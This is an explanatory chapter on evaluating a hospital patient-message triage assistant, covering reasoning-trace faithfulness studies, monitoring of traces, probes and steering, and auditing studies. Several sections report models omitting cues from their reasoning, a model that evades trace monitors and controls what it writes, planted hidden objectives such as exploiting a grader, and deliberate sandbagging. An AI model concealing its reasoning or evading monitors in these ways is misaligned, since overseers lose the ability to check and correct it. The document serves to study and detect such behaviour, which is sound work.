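Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' explanations can leave out planted cues that swayed their answers. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, examined the same question in models that reason at length before answering. It and similar studies planted suggested answers, or metadata that pointed to an answer, and found that the models' explanations were unreliable guides to what had produced their answers. The models tested are now old, but later medical studies use much the same design.

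Afolabi and colleagues ran a hint test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When the prompt ended with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but still followed wrong hints 80% of the time, so its openness did not make it any more accurate. (These figures are not corrected for chance, which would make little difference here, since the models were seldom wrong without a hint.)

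The hints were blunt, in the form "The correct answer is option B", and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat them as instructions. Afolabi and colleagues concede that compliance may be unsurprising. The model's failure to mention the hints in its reasoning is harder to excuse, because patients and their relatives often put hints in messages, and a nurse who reads only the assistant's reasoning would not know that a relative's guess had determined the label.

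### Damaging the reasoning

In another test, the tester keeps the question the same but edits the reasoning trace by cutting it off halfway, deleting a step or swapping a decisive word. The model then continues from the edited text to an answer. If the answer stays the same whatever the edit, the model probably wasn't using the trace to produce it.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions by damaging their reasoning. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the models the change was within 1.6 percentage points. For two models, accuracy rose slightly but significantly when the reasoning was damaged.

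Xu and colleagues accept that a model could recover its original answer after part of its written reasoning is removed, because it can still see the question and solve it again. An unchanged answer therefore does not show that the original reasoning played no part. They also found that nine of the models did about as well with no written reasoning (the median difference was 0.4 points), so for most of the models the questions did not require any. The experiment is informative about questions like these, but much less so about cases that a model can only solve by working through them.

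### Changing a patient detail

If a trace is faithful, a reader should be able to predict from it what the assistant would do with a slightly different patient. The tester reads that the swollen calf is the reason for "urgent" and predicts that the label will change if the calf is normal, then edits the message and runs it to test the prediction.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time, and only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues similarly blanked out the part of the question that each reasoning step quoted, and found that about 10% of the steps mattered.

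One would expect low scores like these even from a good clinician. Suppose the patient has a swollen calf, a recent long flight and a previous clot. Any two of these would justify the label "urgent", so removing one at a time never changes it. All three then count as unused, even if the assistant considered every one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

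Bolla and colleagues found that concepts mattered less behind correct answers (21%) than behind incorrect ones (40%), and less when a model answered consistently. They suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. Chance would account for at least part of this pattern, because a model that is unsure of an answer will often change it when anything in the question changes, and their score does not subtract the changes that would happen anyway. The study is also small, and some figures differ between its tables.

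When Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps, accuracy over all the questions fell by between one and five points, so the removals harmed more answers than they improved. The researchers nevertheless report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. They reach this result by comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT got only about eight questions wrong, so its share of corrected answers is based on those eight.

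Xu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by examining the trace as well as the answer. They changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a severity ("mild" to "severe") or negated a finding ("reports fever" to "does not report fever"). Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that kept its answer was usually right to do so. But its reasoning should at least reflect the change. In 72.9% of cases, the trace did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. In one example, the question changed from acute to chronic mountain sickness, and the model kept reasoning about the acute kind.

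A model might process a new detail, correctly treat it as unimportant and leave it out of the trace, which would make 72.9% an overestimate. When a second model judged the traces by meaning instead of by particular words, the figure was 74.3%, so paraphrase does not explain the result. The figure varied more between models, at 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained in long reasoning, and 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with similar training. All the models in this part of the study had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the best current systems.

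Some answers did change when they shouldn't have. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and both considered ten of them harmful. In one, the answer for a patient with signs of sepsis changed from urgent to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex. The hospital could run the same edits on its own messages, and it would probably learn more from a single result like that than from an average faithfulness score.

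Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. Calling a trace decorative is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because an unfaithful trace also misdescribes what did drive the answer. A decorative trace can still be useful. If the assistant writes "swelling in one calf after a long flight", the nurse can find that line in the message and judge it herself, whatever produced the label. But she shouldn't treat the trace as evidence that the assistant will handle the next patient with a swollen calf the same way.

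### Monitoring by reading traces

A hospital that receives thousands of messages can't have a nurse read every trace, but it might use a second model to flag traces in which the assistant ignored a symptom or relied on something it shouldn't have. This could work even if the traces aren't perfectly faithful, as long as they contain enough evidence of the particular problem.

Reasoning traces seem to have become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and is better at controlling what it writes there.

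OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured this. Astra performs a task, and a monitor model answers a question about what it did. In some tasks, the testers add a cue and ask the monitor whether it influenced Astra's answer, as in the hint test. In others, they ask which steps Astra took to reach a solution, or whether its output has a particular property, such as cheating on a coding problem. The monitor sees the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or all three. The score depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears.

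Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given everything also did worse on Astra, but those given only the actions and outputs did better. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter traces, some of which were nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when its traces were longer.

The gap did not close for a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". The added cue shifted Astra's answers to these questions, but the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the cue, much as in the phone number example. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the cue more often than its predecessor's did. A reviewer might learn more from the final answers to these questions than from the reasoning.

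OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is some reassurance for a hospital, whose assistant has not been told to hide anything. But the shorter, less informative traces also appeared in ordinary tests.

The system card also suggests why the decline might continue. Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that it can use unrelated text to hide the reasoning a task requires. Traces should therefore be most informative on tks that a model can't do without them, and the number of such tasks shrinks as models improve. This fits the finding that the medical exam questions could be answered without written reasoning. Most portal messages are probably easier than exam questions,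 so the assistant's trace may be least informative to a monitor on these routine decisions.

A monitor can also fail when it has the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models analyses of possible security flaws in computer code, along with the code, the reasoning and the correct answers. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the main model studied, the jury was right 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.56, so the task was hard but feasible.

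In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a monitor judge whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor judged every case in a small set correctly, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so this is not evidence that the reasoning helped. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the extra value of summaries and full traces varied substantially with the strength of the model reading them and with whether it could see the original prompt.

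Before the hospital relies on a monitor, it should plant known errors among old messages and compare how many the monitor catches with and without the trace. If the numbers are the same, the traces don't help the monitor catch these errors, however sensible they sound. The hospital would need to repeat the comparison whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, because a more capable model may write down less of its reasoning.

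## Probes, attribution and interventions inside the model

The assistant has to compute a label even when it writes down little of its reasoning, and an evaluator with enough access can record that computation. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, with 3,584 activations per token at each layer.

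Nobody can read these numbers directly, so researchers train classifiers on them, trace an output back through them, split them into simpler parts, or change them and see how the model's behavior changes. Changing them gives the best evidence about what information the model uses. The other methods mostly produce hypotheses that still need testing.

### Linear probes

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the assistant's activations distinguish dangerous messages from harmless ones. She runs a few hundred labelled messages through the model, saves the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

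$$P(\text{hazard} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training the probe sets only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and does not change the model. The evaluator then tests the probe on messages left out of its training. This requires a copy of the model's activations but not its gradients, so a developer could allow it under grey-box access.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The assistant that recognises symptoms and the one that relies on phone numbers both read the same text, so a probe for "there is a phone number at the top" would probably succeed on both. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. It warns that researchers still need to consider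 carefully what follows from the presence of that information.

The probe may also have learned a task that the model never performed, which is possible with 3,584 inputs and only a few hundred examples. Evaluators can check for this by training the same kind of classifier on the words of the message, without the model, or on the activations of a network with random weights. If these classifiers do equally well, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

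### Attribution and its sanity checks

Attribution methods divide responsibility for one output among the parts of the input. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for "urgent" minus its score for "routine". The simplest attribution is the gradient of $s$ with respect to each input, $\partial s / \partial x_i$. For an image, the gradients form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered.

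Gradients can mislead when reasons overlap. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when a patient has a swollen calf and a previous clot, and $s = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$, so that either is enough. For a patient with both, a slight change to either one has no effect. Both gradients are zero, although the score depends on nothing else. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, instead adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ (such as a blank message) to the real input:

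$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each symptom gets 0.5. The attributions add up to the difference in score between the message and the baseline. However, they depend on the baseline, and it isn't obvious what a neutral message from a patient would look like.

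An evaluator can also attribute an output to parts of the network. Each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model computes its next word from the final total. The "logit lens" applies the same computation to an earlier layer's total, showing which words the model would favour if it stopped there.

Attributions are hard to check because they look convincing whether or not they are right. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting from the output end, and drew the saliency maps again. Randomizing all the weights erases what a network has learned, so a map that explained its decisions should change completely. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives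 crisp outlines, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Guided backpropagation was behaving much like an edge detector, so a radiologist who saw a neatly outlined lung in one of its maps would have learned almost nothing about the network.

Failing this test is a good reason to ignore a saliency map, though a map that passes may still be wrong. A vendor that offers saliency maps as evidence should be able to run the test in an afternoon.

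### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list what is there. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite the activations as a sum of many features, of which only a few should be active at once:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

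ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$, which penalises a poor reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the use of many features. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it.

This could help with the phone-number assistant. If a feature named "digits at the start of a message" were strongly active on urgent cases, it would be an excellent lead, and nobody would need to suspect phone numbers beforehand. But the feature might still have no effect on the label.

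According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They list known problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that differ when someone repeats the training with another random seed. Because of the last problem, two inspectors could get different lists of features from the same model without either making a mistake.

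### Changing an activation

To find out whether the model uses some information, an evaluator can alter it and run the model again. Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction $v$ is often the difference between the average activations of two groups of cases, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ has length 1, the evaluator can also erase that direction with $h' = h - (v \cdot h)v$. In activation patching, she inserts activations from a different run, or shifts the current ones towards them. With an autoencoder, she can clamp a feature to a chosen value. All of these interventions need at least de facto white-box access, because she has to write to the activations as well as read them.

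If an evaluator erases the "phone number" direction and the assistant's labels change only on messages with a number at the top, that is good evidence that the assistant relies on phone numbers. She would also need to make changes of the same size in random directions, because any large enough change can alter an answer. If the labels stay the same, that is weaker evidence that the assistant doesn't rely on phone numbers, since the same information may reach the output by another route.

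### Probing a triage model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried most of these methods on a task very close to the hospital assistant's. A physician wrote 200 of their 400 cases, of which 132 contained a hazard, in 18 categories from anaphylaxis to privacy concerns. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

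Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases (15.6%). The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. It detected 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

Basu and colleagues then trained a probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers. The best, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would score a random hazard above a random benign case 98.2% of the time. They subtract 45.1% from this and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

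The subtraction mixes two different quantities. AUROC measures how well the scores rank cases across all thresholds, while 45.1% is a detection rate at one threshold, with a particular false-alarm rate. A fair comparison needs the probe's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. The paper doesn't report this, but its accuracy figure sets limits on it. At layer 23 the probe was right 96.25% of the time, so it made 15 errors in 400 cases. If all 15 were missed hazards, it detected 129 of 144, or 89.6%. If all 15 were false alarms, its false-alarm rate was 5.9%. Whatever the mixture, it detected at least 89.6% of hazards with far fewer false alarms than the model's answers. The gap at a matched false-alarm rate is therefore between 44 and 55 points. The reported figure falls within that range, though more or less by luck.

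The result is less convincing given how the program scored the answers. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which matched none of the phrases and counted as a miss. With a refined parser, Qwen detected 72.9% of hazards, which reduces the gap to between 17 and 27 points, assuming the new parser did not cut false alarms below the probe's rate. The original phrases, such as "call 911", also suit some hazards badly, including the 21 of 144 that concern privacy.

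The remaining gap may also owe little to knowledge that Qwen worked out but failed to use. The probe learned from about 320 labelled cases in each round of testing, so it could pick up what these physicians count as a hazard, while Qwen had only a short instruction. A probe at layer 0, at or right next to the raw words, made 18 errors, against 15 at layer 23, so nearly all the separation was available before the model had done much processing of the message. A classifier trained on the words alone might have done nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

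The mixture of cases is also a problem because 132 of the 144 hazards come from the physician's half. A classifier that flagged every physician-written case would detect 92% of hazards and have an AUROC of about 83% without any knowledge of medicine. The probe must be doing more than that, since it made only 15 errors and such a classifier would make 80. But those 15 errors could include all 12 hazards in the real messages, which are the ones a hospital would want to know about first.

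Some of the gap between the classifier and the model's own answers would probably remain under better tests, because a classifier trained on labelled examples has an advantage over a model that must give its answer in words. A hospital could use that advantage without settling what the model "knows".

### Trying to correct the model

If a model's activations reveal a hazard that its answer omits, a natural next step is to push the model towards the right answer. Basu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and counted, for each, how many previously missed hazards the model detected and how many previously detected hazards it missed.

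| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts turned off (control) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features clamped, at either of two strengths | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
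| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 (control) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. Oddly, turning the hazard concepts off worked best of the fixed settings, and turning off random concepts corrected more misses. The corrections seem to come from disturbing the model in general. The concepts may have too little influence to be useful, since 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

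The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but clamping the top 20 changed no outcome. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. But doubling the intervention's strength and clamping random features also changed nothing, so the intervention may have barely altered the activations. The autoencoder was also not a good one. Basu and colleagues trained it on the activations of only 62,662 tokens, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. They acknowledge that a better one might isolate hazards more effectively.

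The logit lens revealed little. Words such as "emergency" never ranked near the top of Qwen's predictions, even for hazards that Qwen went on to detect. But the lens was applied only at the point where the answer begins, and few answers begin with "emergency".

Steering did best. The direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At strength 5 it had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could run the random control at strength 10. They also calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, which makes it look better than it would on new patients. The comparison leaves out the benign cases too. A model that called everything urgent would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, so a gain on hazards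 means little unless false alarms are also counted.

Even on this generous count, steering left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. A vendor that can detect a model's errors from its activations may have made no progress on repairing the model. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answer unchanged and using the probe as an independent monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. They also think retraining might succeed where steering failed, but they did not test this.

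### Do auditors need to look inside?

Basu and colleagues knew they were looking for missed hazards, but an auditor usually has to find out what is wrong. To measure how well auditors do this, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know about it to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the automated grader used in its training. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed had only black-box access, and the result is often taken as evidence that examining a model's internals helps auditors.

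However, the winners could search the training data as well as examine the weights, so the result doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and trained them not to confess to the behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

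With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. The most successful of these had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and raised the rate to 58.0%. The white-box tools included autoencoders, the logit lens and steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Steering the models towards "honesty" reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, lower than with chat alone, because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

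The autoencoder had some successes. In one model with a planted bias against AI regulation, chat alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder's features about regulation raised this to 8, but a black-box tool revealed the bias in 15.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the autoencoder and the logit lens gave results only for a fixed set of 50 prompts, while the best black-box tools could generate new prompts to follow up the agent's suspicions. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

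*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports discouraging results from an adversarial game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, then two of five once they could retrain the models. Probes worked better than questioning but raised false alarms.

The closest experiment to the hospital's problem is in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026). They planted biases in a small language model that answered medical questions, for example a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 such models. White-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Questioning worked best when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. The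 training method also affected how much the tools revealed, even among models that showed the bias reliably. A tool's success rate on planted flaws may therefore depend partly on how they were planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Auditing a model through its predictions alone can work extremely well when the model is fairly simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about a patient. They planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of age, and left 8 models clean. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In a side test on two clean networks, access to the weights barely improved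 its description of what they computed. Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), found no measurable benefit from access to the weights of small simulated networks, as long as the auditor could run calculations.

Astra's weakness was false alarms. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Astra's error rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, where the hospital put the chance of a hidden shortcut at 30%. If any reported problem counts as a flag, a flag raises that chance only to about 32%. But Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first, and a program could check each report by querying the model. If the hospital counts only the first problem, and only when it passes the check, a flag raises the chance to about 62% and a clean result lowers it to about 3%. These numbers are rough because there were only eight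 clean models, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been real irregularities.

They are also probably too favourable to apply to the hospital's assistant. The planted flaws were large, the prompt named the three kinds to look for, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. A model with 25 inputs is also much easier to test thoroughly than one that accepts any message a patient might write.

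Tools that examine a model's internals have not generally worked better than good questioning, although they sometimes find things that ordinary chat misses. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most important failures that behavioural tests miss. They list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems. The hospital's more immediate problem is that it licenses its model and can't see the activations, so it would have to ask the developer to run a probe or supply the data for one. It can start questioning the assistant today. If the developer offers access, the hospital should plant a few flaws of its own and check whether the extra tools help to find them.

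## Which knowledge an answer depends on

Even without access to activations, a hospital can learn a good deal about where an answer comes from by changing a possible source and running the assistant again. An answer depends on a source if it would have been different without that source, or with another version of it. For a source $K$, a replacement $K'$ and the original answer $y$, the strength of this knowledge dependency is

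$$D = P(y \mid K) - P(y \mid K'),$$

with everything else held constant. Since the labels can vary between runs, the tester has to run each version several times. The result also depends on the replacement. Deleting a patient's age may make no difference to the label, while changing it from 30 to 80 does.

| The answer may depend on | Example | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of the input | The callback number at the top of a message | Delete or change the feature | Black-box |
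| A retrieved document | A guideline passage | Remove or rewrite the passage | Black-box, plus control of the search results |
| Training, as stored in the weights | What the model learned about blood clots | Run the model with no documents | Black-box, plus control of the search results |
| | | Estimate the influence of training examples | White-box, plus the training data |
| | | Search the training data for matching text | The training data |
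| An outside component | The supplier's model, a drug database | Swap versions, guided by an inventory | Outside-the-box information and a choice of versions |

The hospital can do most of this itself, but it can't trace an answer to particular training examples, because the developer holds the training data.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

As with the phone numbers, the hard part is thinking of what to change, especially in medical imaging, where a model may use a cue that no doctor would look at.

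Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so an image's source strongly predicted whether it showed pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

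Zech and colleagues found this problem by testing at another site, then looked for the cause. They trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image indicated the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image. As with a probe, this shows only that the information was available.

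The better evidence comes from training sets of 20,000 patients built to differ only in where pneumonia was common. When Mount Sinai and NIH both had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals together and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

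Signs of trouble were also visible without images from a third hospital. The network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, because it can't use the hospital as a clue when every image comes from the same one. A buyer can therefore spot this kind of shortcut with almost no effort by asking for scores broken down by site.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained one network on each of two such datasets. Both networks scored above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset, but on the other dataset one scored 0.76 and the other 0.70.

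The external test showed a problem but did not identify the cue. To find it, the researchers used saliency maps and a second kind of network that redraws an uninfected patient's X-ray to look like an infected patient's. Both methods highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, among other things. The researchers then swapped markers between images. In one uninfected patient's X-ray, the swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

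DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. For example, if more men than women have the disease everywhere, a network that recognises men will do fairly well everywhere. They conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence is mixed. They showed that a network can learn to recognise a patient's sex, but not that their COVID-19 networks relied on it. Their evidence about the markers is much stronger, because inspection suggested that the networks used them and an ordinary change to the input confirmed it.

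An evaluator can also check a dataset for shortcuts before a diagnostic model is trained on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one suspected cue, such as sharpness or contrast. They detected both cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. That result is reassuring only about the cues tested. One of the three datasets came from BIMCV, a Spanish project that also supplied the images of infected patients for one of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, where combining them with another collection created new shortcuts.

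### The asthma rule

Testing at another hospital would probably not have caught a well-known shortcut learned by a medical prediction model. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of its methods produced readable rules. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), someone reading them noticed a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

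The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, they would have missed the treatment that made the prediction true.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but had no way to find out what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

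Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. Their model adds up a separate contribution from each feature $x_j$ and from a few pairs of features:

$$g(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death and $g$ is a fixed transformation, such as the log odds. A doctor can read each $f_j$ as a graph. The model had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is hard to interpret. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could correct this by setting its graph to zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

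Of the three examples, this one most clearly supports inspection, because the rule would also have held in records from any other hospital that treated asthmatic patients aggressively. But people could inspect this model because it had only 56 terms, and nobody can read a language model that way. They also needed some medical knowledge to see that the rule was dangerous.

The hospital's message archive could mislead an assistant in the same way. Suppose transplant patients have a special phone line for emergencies. Their portal messages would then be mostly about minor matters, and an assistant trained on them might learn to treat a past transplant as a sign that a message is less urgent.

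### Two guidelines with the same advice

Retrieved documents are easier to test than input features, because the hospital has a list of them. The usual method is leave-one-out, in which the tester removes one document at a time and checks whether the answer changes. It fails when two documents contain the same information, a problem it shares with the tests that removed one symptom at a time.

Suppose a patient who started a new drug last week asks about a mild rash. The search returns guidelines A and B, which both advise that such a rash can wait, and the assistant marks the message routine. The tester reruns it with every combination of the guidelines. Two different assistants might give these results:

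| Guidelines supplied | Assistant that uses the guidelines | Assistant that relies on its training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Routine | Routine |
| A only | Routine | Routine |
| B only | Routine | Routine |
| Neither | Urgent | Routine |
| **Leave-one-out credit** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| **Shapley credit** | A: ½, B: ½ | A: 0, B: 0 |

Leave-one-out gives neither guideline any credit in either column, so it can't distinguish an assistant with two copies of the advice from one that ignores both. Shapley values, which come from game theory, can. They average a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the assistant answers "routine" with the set of documents $S$, and 0 otherwise, then with $n$ documents in the set $N$,

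$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the first column, A changes the answer if it comes first and has no effect if it comes second, so $\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The same is true of B. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the axioms behind this result, and two of them are enough here. The credits must add up to the documents' total effect, and documents that contribute equally must get equal credit.

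Suppose reports of serious reactions lead the hospital to revise guideline A to call for a same-day appointment. Guideline B, an old copy on a department's web page, is now out of date but still in the search index. Staff who relied on leave-one-out would believe that B had no effect and might leave it there. The assistant would then receive contradictory advice, and if it followed B, the patient would wait. The Shapley result would put B on the list of documents to check whenever the advice changes.

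The second assistant's label doesn't depend on either guideline, so revising A or deleting B may have no effect. The hospital would have to change the assistant's instructions or retrain it.

With two guidelines, the tester could have learned most of this by removing both at once. Shapley values also don't predict which guideline the assistant will follow when the two conflict, so the hospital has to run the revised pair to find out.

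In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long documents and found that 19.5% of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. A human review suggested that the true share was closer to a third. The share was highest for financial reports, at 54%. Clinical guidelines probably also repeat many facts in their summaries and flow charts.

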